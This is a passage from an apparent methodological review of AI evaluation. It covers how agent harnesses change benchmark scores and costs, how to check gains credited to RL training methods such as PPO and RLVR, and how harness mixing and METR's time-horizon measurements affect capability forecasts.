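Some pairings of model and harness still had large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, while Claude Code does. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-swe-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, in two runs each, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

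Many published harness gains would fail this kind of check. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks has about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference, and that one on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares pairs of harnesses on 80 private coding tasks and finds no clear winner, but its intervals are about 11 and 17 points wide. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 from changing only the harness. That is a gain of six or seven tasks out of 89, so it needs repeated runs before anyone can rely on it.

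*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 2 scores for models in four harnesses, averaged over four attempts at each task. MiniMax-M3 scored 39.6% in OpenCode and 21.6% in DeepAgents, a gap of 18.0 points. A small Qwen model's score varied by only 2.6 points across the four harnesses, and DeepSeek got its best score in DeepAgents, where MiniMax-M3 got its worst. The choice of harness can therefore have a large effect, but that effect is usually specific to one model.

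### Differences in cost

Harnesses with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, harness scores differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

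The factor of 40 is probably much too high. Goose's reported total comes to about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. Agents normally resend the earlier conversation at every step, and Liu and Han found that even mini-swe-agent, which sends very little, starts each request with about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Goose's count therefore seems to omit most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, which used other models and tasks, OpenCode averaged 331,000 tokens per task and Goose 249,000, a ratio of only 1.3.

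Better-measured differences are usually between a few percent and fourfold. Liu and Han priced every run from its own token counts:

| Model and tasks | Most expensive harness compared with cheapest, per run |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hardest | 3.2 to 4.0 times |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hardest | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hardest | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hardest | 1.08 times |
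| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the other 445 | 1.03 times |

Token use depends on the length of the fixed instructions, how much history the harness keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, about twenty times as many as mini-swe-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two took about the same number of steps, so Claude Code used more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-swe-agent took 141 steps instead of 104, and it used the most tokens even though its instructions were the shortest.

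Higher spending often didn't improve results. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, but fully completed 24.8% of the general tasks, compared with 31.0% in OpenClaw. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in a harness called Pi, though it scored 1.5 points lower in Pi. GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens per solved task in every harness. The cheapest harness, like the most accurate one, depends on the model.

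These cost differences help explain Gundlach and colleagues' result. If two harnesses solve nearly the same number of tasks but one costs four times as much, the harness effect will appear almost zero when measured by accuracy alone but large when measured at equal cost.

### Whether harness gaps shrink as models improve

Harness gaps tend to be smaller for stronger models on tasks that are easy for them, but there is no good evidence that the gaps shrink on hard tasks. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the gap was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Some of that narrowing is a ceiling effect.

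Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern at scores near 70, where the ceiling matters less. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because one very bad harness both lowers a model's average and widens its spread. Ranking the ten models by their best score weakens the correlation to about −0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. But a wide spread tends to raise the best score, which biases this measure in the opposite direction, so the real correlation is probably between the two.

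The percentage of tasks completed in full still depended on the harness, even for the strongest model. It varied by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea most directly, registering in advance the prediction that stronger models would show smaller gaps between harnesses. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a plain loop of thinking and acting, one that added a planner and a rater, and one that wrote a full plan before acting. The table gives the gap between the best and worst harness, leaving out attempts affected by a software bug.

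| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

On the easier questions, the gap falls steadily from Anthropic's weakest model to its strongest, as Starace predicted. On the harder questions, Opus has the largest gap. GPT-5.5, also a strong model, hardly depends on the harness at either level.

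The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts affected by the bug, which mostly hit Anthropic's models in the two planning harnesses. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them could inflate the planning harnesses' scores if the bug occurred more often on difficult questions, so the true gap may well be between the two figures. The plain loop also had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Even 14 points is a large effect for such a strong model, and Starace's prediction fails on the harder questions with either figure.

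The harness gap seems to depend at least as much on task difficulty as on model strength. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scores about 30 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness than with its own adapter. A stronger model needs less help with tasks it can already do, but people then give it longer and harder ones, where a lost conclusion or a missing tool can matter again. Evaluators should therefore remeasure the gap for each new model, on tasks it still sometimes fails.

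## Checking gains credited to a training method

If a new model beats an older one in the same harness and with the same inference compute, the gain comes from learning. Developers usually make the more specific claim that a particular training method produced the gain. But two training runs can differ in many other ways, any of which may have raised the score.

### PPO and TRPO

A well-known example comes from reinforcement learning for simulated robots. TRPO (2015) and PPO (2017) both train a network to choose actions, and both try to stop any single update from changing the network's behaviour too much. TRPO limits the average difference between the old and new action probabilities. PPO uses the ratio

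ρ = new probability of an action / old probability of that action

and removes the incentive to push it outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Researchers call this clipping. PPO got higher scores than TRPO, and many people credited clipping.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the program rescaled rewards, set the initial weights differently, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. The TRPO programs had none of these extras, so Engstrom and colleagues ran each algorithm with and without them on three simulated movement tasks. They trained at least 80 agents for each score.

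| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison was between the first and last rows, where PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 points. The Shapley value attributes 408, 397 and 288 points to the extras and 93, 73 and −68 to the choice of algorithm. The extras account for more than 80% of the gain on the first two tasks. On Humanoid, their contribution is larger than the total gain because TRPO with extras beats PPO.

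TRPO may have had a small advantage here, since Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of extras but gave PPO the standard set. That advantage doesn't apply to the plain versions without extras, whose scores are never more than 99 points apart. Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well is a little too strong. It holds on Humanoid, but on Walker2d PPO scored 425 points lower without clipping.

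### Re-run the starting model

Similar disputes began in 2025 over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In RLVR, a language model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. The reported gain is the trained model's score minus the starting model's, so understating the starting score inflates the gain as much as overstating the final one.

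Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in seven popular RLVR papers with official figures and standardised re-tests. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly tested starting model.

One of the seven comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model started at 49.4%, and training with correct answers added 29.1 points. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% for the same starting model, and two other papers report 63.6% and 64.8%.

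With a starting score of 64.3%, the gain would be only 14.2 points, but that subtraction compares scores from two different test set-ups. A commenter on the forum version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, pointed out that a better set-up might raise the trained model's score by 15 points too. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should ideally be tested the same way, but as far as they knew, the trained weights from the papers had not been released. The low starting scores therefore make the size of the gains uncertain, but they don't show that the gains are zero.

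A fair re-run gives both models the same prompt, answer format, sampling settings and token limit, because all of these can change the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, shifted accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware shifted it by up to 8 points.

The starting model, like any older model in a comparison, should get a second run with the best prompt known for it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from Shao's team, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen model's score by 19.4 points. If a prompt can produce most of a gain, training may have taught the model little beyond how to handle the test.

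Gains from better answer formatting should be checked separately from gains in reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught a model to format its answers correctly. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which is better evidence of improved reasoning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that training can also turn abstentions into confident answers, some of which will be right by luck.

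### Add a control with a meaningless reward

Even a gain that was measured fairly might not depend on the reward. To test this, Shao and colleagues changed what earned a reward but kept the same questions and training algorithm.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
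| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss is the cleanest control, because rewarding wrong answers still gives the model some information. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, and the model had to produce a readable answer to match them. Rewarding correct answers produced a 29.1-point gain, which was 7.7 points, or about a quarter of the total, more than the coin toss produced.

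Even random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues found this using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Random rewards should produce updates that cancel out on average, but they argue that clipping upsets this balance. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability, a word with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before clipping applies, while a word with a 90% probability can rise to 100%. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

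Before training, this Qwen model wrote Python in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, yet these answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for its other answers. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with Python to about 96%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, so a large part of the random-reward gain was available without training.

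When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, behaved as expected.

Contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether models could complete benchmark problems from their opening words. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can help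 even without contamination, and that making a model's output more predictable is not enough to improve it. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

A coin toss removes information from the reward, but the model can still infer from the questions what kind of task it faces. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that also replaced the questions with random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. To find out what the training data contributed, an experimenter should therefore also include a run with meaningless questions.

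Correct rewards still had a clear advantage in Shao and colleagues' runs on the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. With correct rewards, the model also used Python more at first and then less, as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. The control mainly shows that MATH-500 was a poor test of this model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls as a routine part of RLVR research.

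### Repeat across seeds and model families

A model's score can change with the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a run. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on small benchmarks, for which they recommend at least ten seeds. AIME 2024, for example, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Picking the best of several noisy scores would also exaggerate a training gain, as it did in searches for better harnesses.

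They then re-tested published models with one set-up. These are some of their averages over ten seeds:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B, starting model** | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting model** | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, starting model** | 3.3 | 0.0 |
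| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points, but the models showed no significant improvement in the re-test. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on the 2024 questions but not on the 2025 ones, which suggests that their training, or the choices made during it, fitted the older test too closely. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero improved on both. RLVR can therefore produce real gains in small models, but a published gain is not enough to show that it did.

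Repeating a test with different seeds measures only the randomness of testing. It doesn't show whether a second training run with the same method would work as well, which is why Engstrom and colleagues trained many agents. Training many language models is much more expensive, but even three runs can reveal that a method works only some of the time.

A method also needs testing on models from different families, since models with different training data start with different behaviors. Shao and colleagues re-tested two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that uses the model's own majority answers in place of answers known to be correct. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on Llama and on OLMo, a family with open training data. Random rewards also did little for those two families, or made them worse. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects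 such surprising results to how well a model already fits the task. A gain shown only on Qwen might come from a good method or from a behavior specific to Qwen.

### Compare one attempt with many

Suppose a gain passes all these checks. Training may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may have made occasional successes more reliable. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all problems. If c of n attempts at a problem were correct, the estimate for that problem is

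pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

In this invented example, training improves pass@1 but makes pass@100 worse:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
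| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In all three areas, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-weight starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The paper concludes that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

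With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The result also held in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

The choice of algorithm mattered little, as with PPO and TRPO. Yue and colleagues trained with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the starting model's pass@256. On their main test set, the shortfall was 42.6 to 43.9 points for all six. A developer who credits a new RLVR algorithm with a large gain therefore needs to show that an older one, with the same data and tuning, would not have done as well. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one,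 did raise the score at every number of attempts.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss with 5 or 10 attempts. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose curves usually crossed at higher numbers of attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports the view that training mainly improves reliability. A small model got 29 problems right only after training, but the starting model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. These were school word problems, so the result is only weak evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability.

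### Evidence that training adds abilities

A fall in the total number of problems solved can hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and reports that the trained model could solve some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of these apparent gains may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Stronger evidence of gains is that training only on problems the model had initially failed raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that losses occur because training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one.

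*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the clearest example of a new ability. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. A rise from 0% to 100% is hard to describe as better reliability, but the result concerns one narrow family of puzzles and a training schedule that people designed for it. The paper also cites ProRL, a study of prolonged training that reported new abilities on puzzles where the starting model had done poorly.

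The evidence for agents is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-weight model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that it solved, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. An agent trained to copy expert solutions to the same training problems solved only 73 questions. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine that the imitation-trained agent missed, and missed one that it solved.

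The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less useful on long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of finishing a multi-step task is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time finishes about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model finishes about once in 13. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, but a practically impossible task has become feasible with repeated attempts.

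Work from 2026 therefore mostly rejects a simple answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that RLVR improves reliability where the starting model already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This fits most of the results here, but the puzzle result goes beyond it because the starting model had shown no sign of success.

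### Small open models and frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, trained with far less computing power than frontier companies use. Shao and colleagues limited their claim about existing abilities to open-source training at that scale, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. AlphaGo Zero's network started from random weights, so reinforcement learning can create abilities given enough experience. The small-model studies therefore don't prove that frontier models learn nothing new from reinforcement learning.

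Frontier training may or may not pass these checks. No published test seems to compare a current frontier model with its own starting model at large k, or to include a random-reward control. Outsiders can't run such a test, because companies don't release the starting weights of their closed models. They can test the finished model on problems written after its training ended, but that only guards against contamination.

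The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to use the model. A user who gets one answer benefits from a higher pass@1 whatever caused it, and can use a high pass@256 only if they can recognise the correct attempt. The distinction matters more for a claim that a particular method caused the gain. A company could test such a claim by training two copies of the same starting model for the same number of steps, one with its real rewards and one with random rewards, and publishing both scores on new problems.

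## Reading a trend and making a forecast

Forecasters seldom have the evidence to check gains one at a time. They usually plot the best published scores against release dates, fit a line and extend it. If models, harnesses and inference compute all changed along the way, the slope of that line combines three kinds of progress. On a scale where the effects roughly add up, such as logits,

observed slope = slope from models + slope from harnesses + slope from inference compute

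Gains from better models may continue as long as developers can find more training compute, more data and better methods. A harness gain may be a single jump, because a team can replace a poor harness with a good one only once. Extra inference compute raises scores only while somebody is willing to pay for it. Anyone who extends the combined trend assumes that all three sources of gain will continue at their past rates.

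### How mixed harnesses steepen a line

In this invented example, two models came out a year apart, and the newer one scores 15 points higher in either harness. The last column extends each line by another year.

| Harness for old model, new model | Old model | New model | Rise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, simple | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Rich, rich | 40 | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Simple, rich | 20 | 55 | 35 | 90 |
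| Rich, simple | 40 | 35 | −5 | 30 |

Drawing the trend line from the old model's score in the simple harness to the new model's score in the rich one more than doubles the slope. The resulting forecast of 90% is 20 points too high even for the rich harness, because it includes another harness improvement of the same size next year.

Real harness differences can be larger than this. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in this harness, which the paper calls low elicitation. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%, which the paper calls high elicitation. The 29-point gap is not purely a harness effect, because highly elicited systems often use more inference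 compute and prompts tailored to the benchmark.

The forecast of benchmark scores has two steps. The first is a straight line fitted to the ratings of leading models by release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The second is an S-shaped curve fitted to convert ratings into benchmark scores. On older data from other benchmarks, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates.

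The low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 was 54% and used only results from the simple harness. For the high-elicitation forecast, which was 87%, Pimpale and colleagues added public leaderboard scores to those results, so the curve mixed weakly and strongly elicited systems.

Better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 1.2 logits, but the two forecasts differ by about 1.7 logits. If the advantage from elicitation had stayed at 1.2, the high forecast would have been about 80% instead of 87%. Mixing the data would produce this kind of steepening, but it would also appear if good harnesses helped newer models more.

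### How the forecasts turned out

The high forecast, 87%, was fairly good but probably a few points too high. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that scores on the benchmark had risen from 40% to more than 80% in a year.

The low forecast was probably too low. There doesn't seem to be a published run of a January 2026 model in the same simple harness, but the largest harness effect Epoch AI found on this benchmark was 15 points. Subtracting that from 80% leaves 65%, well above 54%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this possibility, because most of their data came from before models learned to make good use of long reasoning. Assuming a constant elicitation advantage would have given a forecast of 80%, which is close to the actual result, but perhaps only because two errors cancelled out. Models improved faster than expected, and elaborate harnesses added less than expected.

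Pimpale and colleagues expected the score with high elicitation to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Their curve assumed a maximum score of 100%, a problem that no choice of harness would fix. OpenAI's audit found that about one task in six had tests that reject correct solutions, so an agent that solved every task correctly might score only about 84%, unless it happened to write the fix the tests expected or remembered it from training. An S-shaped curve needs a realistic ceiling, especially when the forecast is close to it.

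The gap between the forecasts also depends on how much work has gone into eliciting good scores. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts for January 2026 were much closer together, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far less of that work had been done on Cybench. A narrow gap between low and high elicitation can therefore mean that nobody has built a good harness yet.

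### Keeping the comparison constant

The simplest remedy is to use one harness for the whole series, as SWE-bench's maintainers do with mini-swe-agent. This keeps harness improvements from contributing to the trend, but scores still depend on how well each model works with that harness. A 2024 harness may discard the private reasoning that a 2026 model learned to rely on, in which case the trend would understate progress.

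Re-running the old models in the current harness avoids that problem, provided the old models are still available and are run with the best prompts known for them. If only some are available, a forecaster can join the old and new series using a model tested in both harnesses. Suppose models A and B scored 20 and 30 in the old harness, and B and C scored 45 and 60 in the new one. Adding the 10-point gain from A to B to the 15-point gain from B to C gives a model improvement of about 25 points. Subtracting A's score from C's gives 40, because it also counts the 15 points B gained from the change of harness. The estimate of 25 is reliable only if the gap between A and B would have been similar in the new harness.

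Starace cites work by Ndzomga (2026) on 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the harness made predictions of exact scores less accurate but left the ranking of systems stable. Predicting which of two models will do better is therefore safer than predicting when either will reach 90%, when the harness may change.

A trend also needs a stated budget, either in tokens or in dollars. A token budget doesn't account for the higher price per token of a larger model. A fixed dollar budget buys more computation each year as prices fall, so the trend includes progress in hardware and efficiency. METR's *Notes* page lists a July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham of ways to compare agents whose performance changes with spending. Reporting scores at several budgets is better than reporting one, because it shows whether a new model is more capable at the same budget or only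 at a larger one.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters can also express a harness gain as an amount of training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. If S(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C, and a new harness raises that score to S*, the gain is the number k for which

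S(kC) = S*

Suppose a score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and a harness adds 3.5 points. The compute-equivalent gain is 10^(3.5/5), or about 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much more training compute would match the gains from five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting, harnesses, choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. Most matched the gain from more than a fivefold increase, and some from more than a twentyfold increase. The additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Gundlach and colleagues cite one of the examples, an agent harness called LATS, as equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute.

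These factors can be converted into time using an estimate, cited by Pimpale and colleagues, that the compute used in large training runs doubled about every nine months. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 21 months of growth in compute, and a twentyfold gain about 39 months. Training methods also improved during those months, so each gain equals fewer months of overall progress.

The measure is sensitive to how quickly the score rises with compute. If the score in the example rose by only 1 point per tenfold increase, the same 3.5-point harness gain would be equivalent to more than 3,000 times the training compute. The number would be that large mainly because more training hardly helps on such a benchmark. Some improvements have no compute equivalent. For example, a model with a browser can look up today's news, which it could not learn from any amount of training on old text.

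The 2023 estimates are now mostly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to use tools and to reason at length, so multiplying a current model's training compute by five to account for those techniques would count part of the gain twice.

Gundlach and colleagues made a similar conversion with prices when they equated a hundredfold saving from a harness switch with two years of falling prices. With prices falling about tenfold a year, the general formula is

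years of price decline = log₁₀(old cost / new cost)

By this formula, the fourfold cost difference Liu and Han measured between harnesses equals about seven months of falling prices, and their 1.08-fold difference equals about 12 days. Two years is thus close to the upper end of what a harness switch can save. A switch also saves money only once, whereas prices may fall again next year.

### METR's time horizon

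METR produces probably the best-known trend in AI capabilities, and critics have often questioned its choice of harness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs an agent six times on each one and fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes of human time, though agents usually finish such tasks faster than people do.

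A harness that doubled every model's horizon would shift the trend line up without changing its doubling time, but one that doubled only the newest model's horizon would make the line steeper. Suppose the models alone double their horizon every 7 months, which is a fourfold increase over 14 months. If the newest model also has a harness that doubles its horizon, the measured increase is eightfold, and the doubling time appears to be 4.7 months.

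METR picks a harness for each new model by trying the model on a small set of development tasks before the main test. It first developed one of its harnesses, Triframe, for OpenAI's o1-preview. Choosing harnesses this way comes closer to holding effort constant than to holding the software constant, but the effort has varied too. According to Starace, METR's original paper describes two to three engineer-weeks of harness tuning for two of its models and lighter work on the rest, and treats the results as reasonable lower bounds. If the two models that got more tuning were among the newest, the original trend line was slightly too steep.

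Critics had the opposite worry, because METR mostly uses its own general-purpose harnesses, while programmers use products such as Claude Code and Codex, which companies have spent a lot of time improving. If those products had made agents much more capable, METR's line would be too low and would rise too slowly while the products were improving.

In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this on two models:

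| Model | METR's harness | Company's harness | Bootstrap samples in which the company's harness did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

A bootstrap sample is a new set of results drawn at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed. Recalculating the horizons on many such samples shows how easily chance could reverse a comparison. For Opus 4.5, the comparison came out each way in about half the samples. For GPT-5, Triframe was ahead in most samples, but not enough for statistical significance. The percentages don't measure how large the differences were.

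ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each step, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several rate them. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor, and Claude Code can start helper agents. Codex and Claude Code also have much longer instructions. None of this extra engineering produced a detectable gain here, and earlier checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found no major improvement either.

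The test is decent evidence that the lack of commercial harnesses did not badly distort METR's trend line. The horizon grew quickly in 2025 even though METR hardly used Claude Code or Codex for its published figures, so the engineering in those products can't be the main cause of the growth. Better models and more inference compute are likelier causes. The test doesn't show that harnesses are unimportant, since all four harnesses in it gave the model tools and a working loop.

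Jurkovic checked several ways in which the test might have been unfair to the products. Claude Code might have needed more tokens, but raising its limit from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary horizon. He re-scored correct answers that had failed because of extra spaces or line breaks. His versions of the products were still imperfect, and he used GPT-5 instead of the variant trained for Codex. He doubts that this variant would more than double the horizon, but a doubling would equal seven months of progress at METR's original rate, so the result could still be well off.

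The products are also designed for people who check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering more help, though no user was there to respond. Codex might therefore help a programmer working alongside it in ways that METR's fully automatic tasks can't measure.

### What can bend the time-horizon line

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and critics point out that it has few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The uncertainty is therefore largest for the newest models, which matter most for a forecast.

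The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies all of them equally doesn't affect the doubling time.

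However, successive doublings of the time horizon may not require equal improvements in the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

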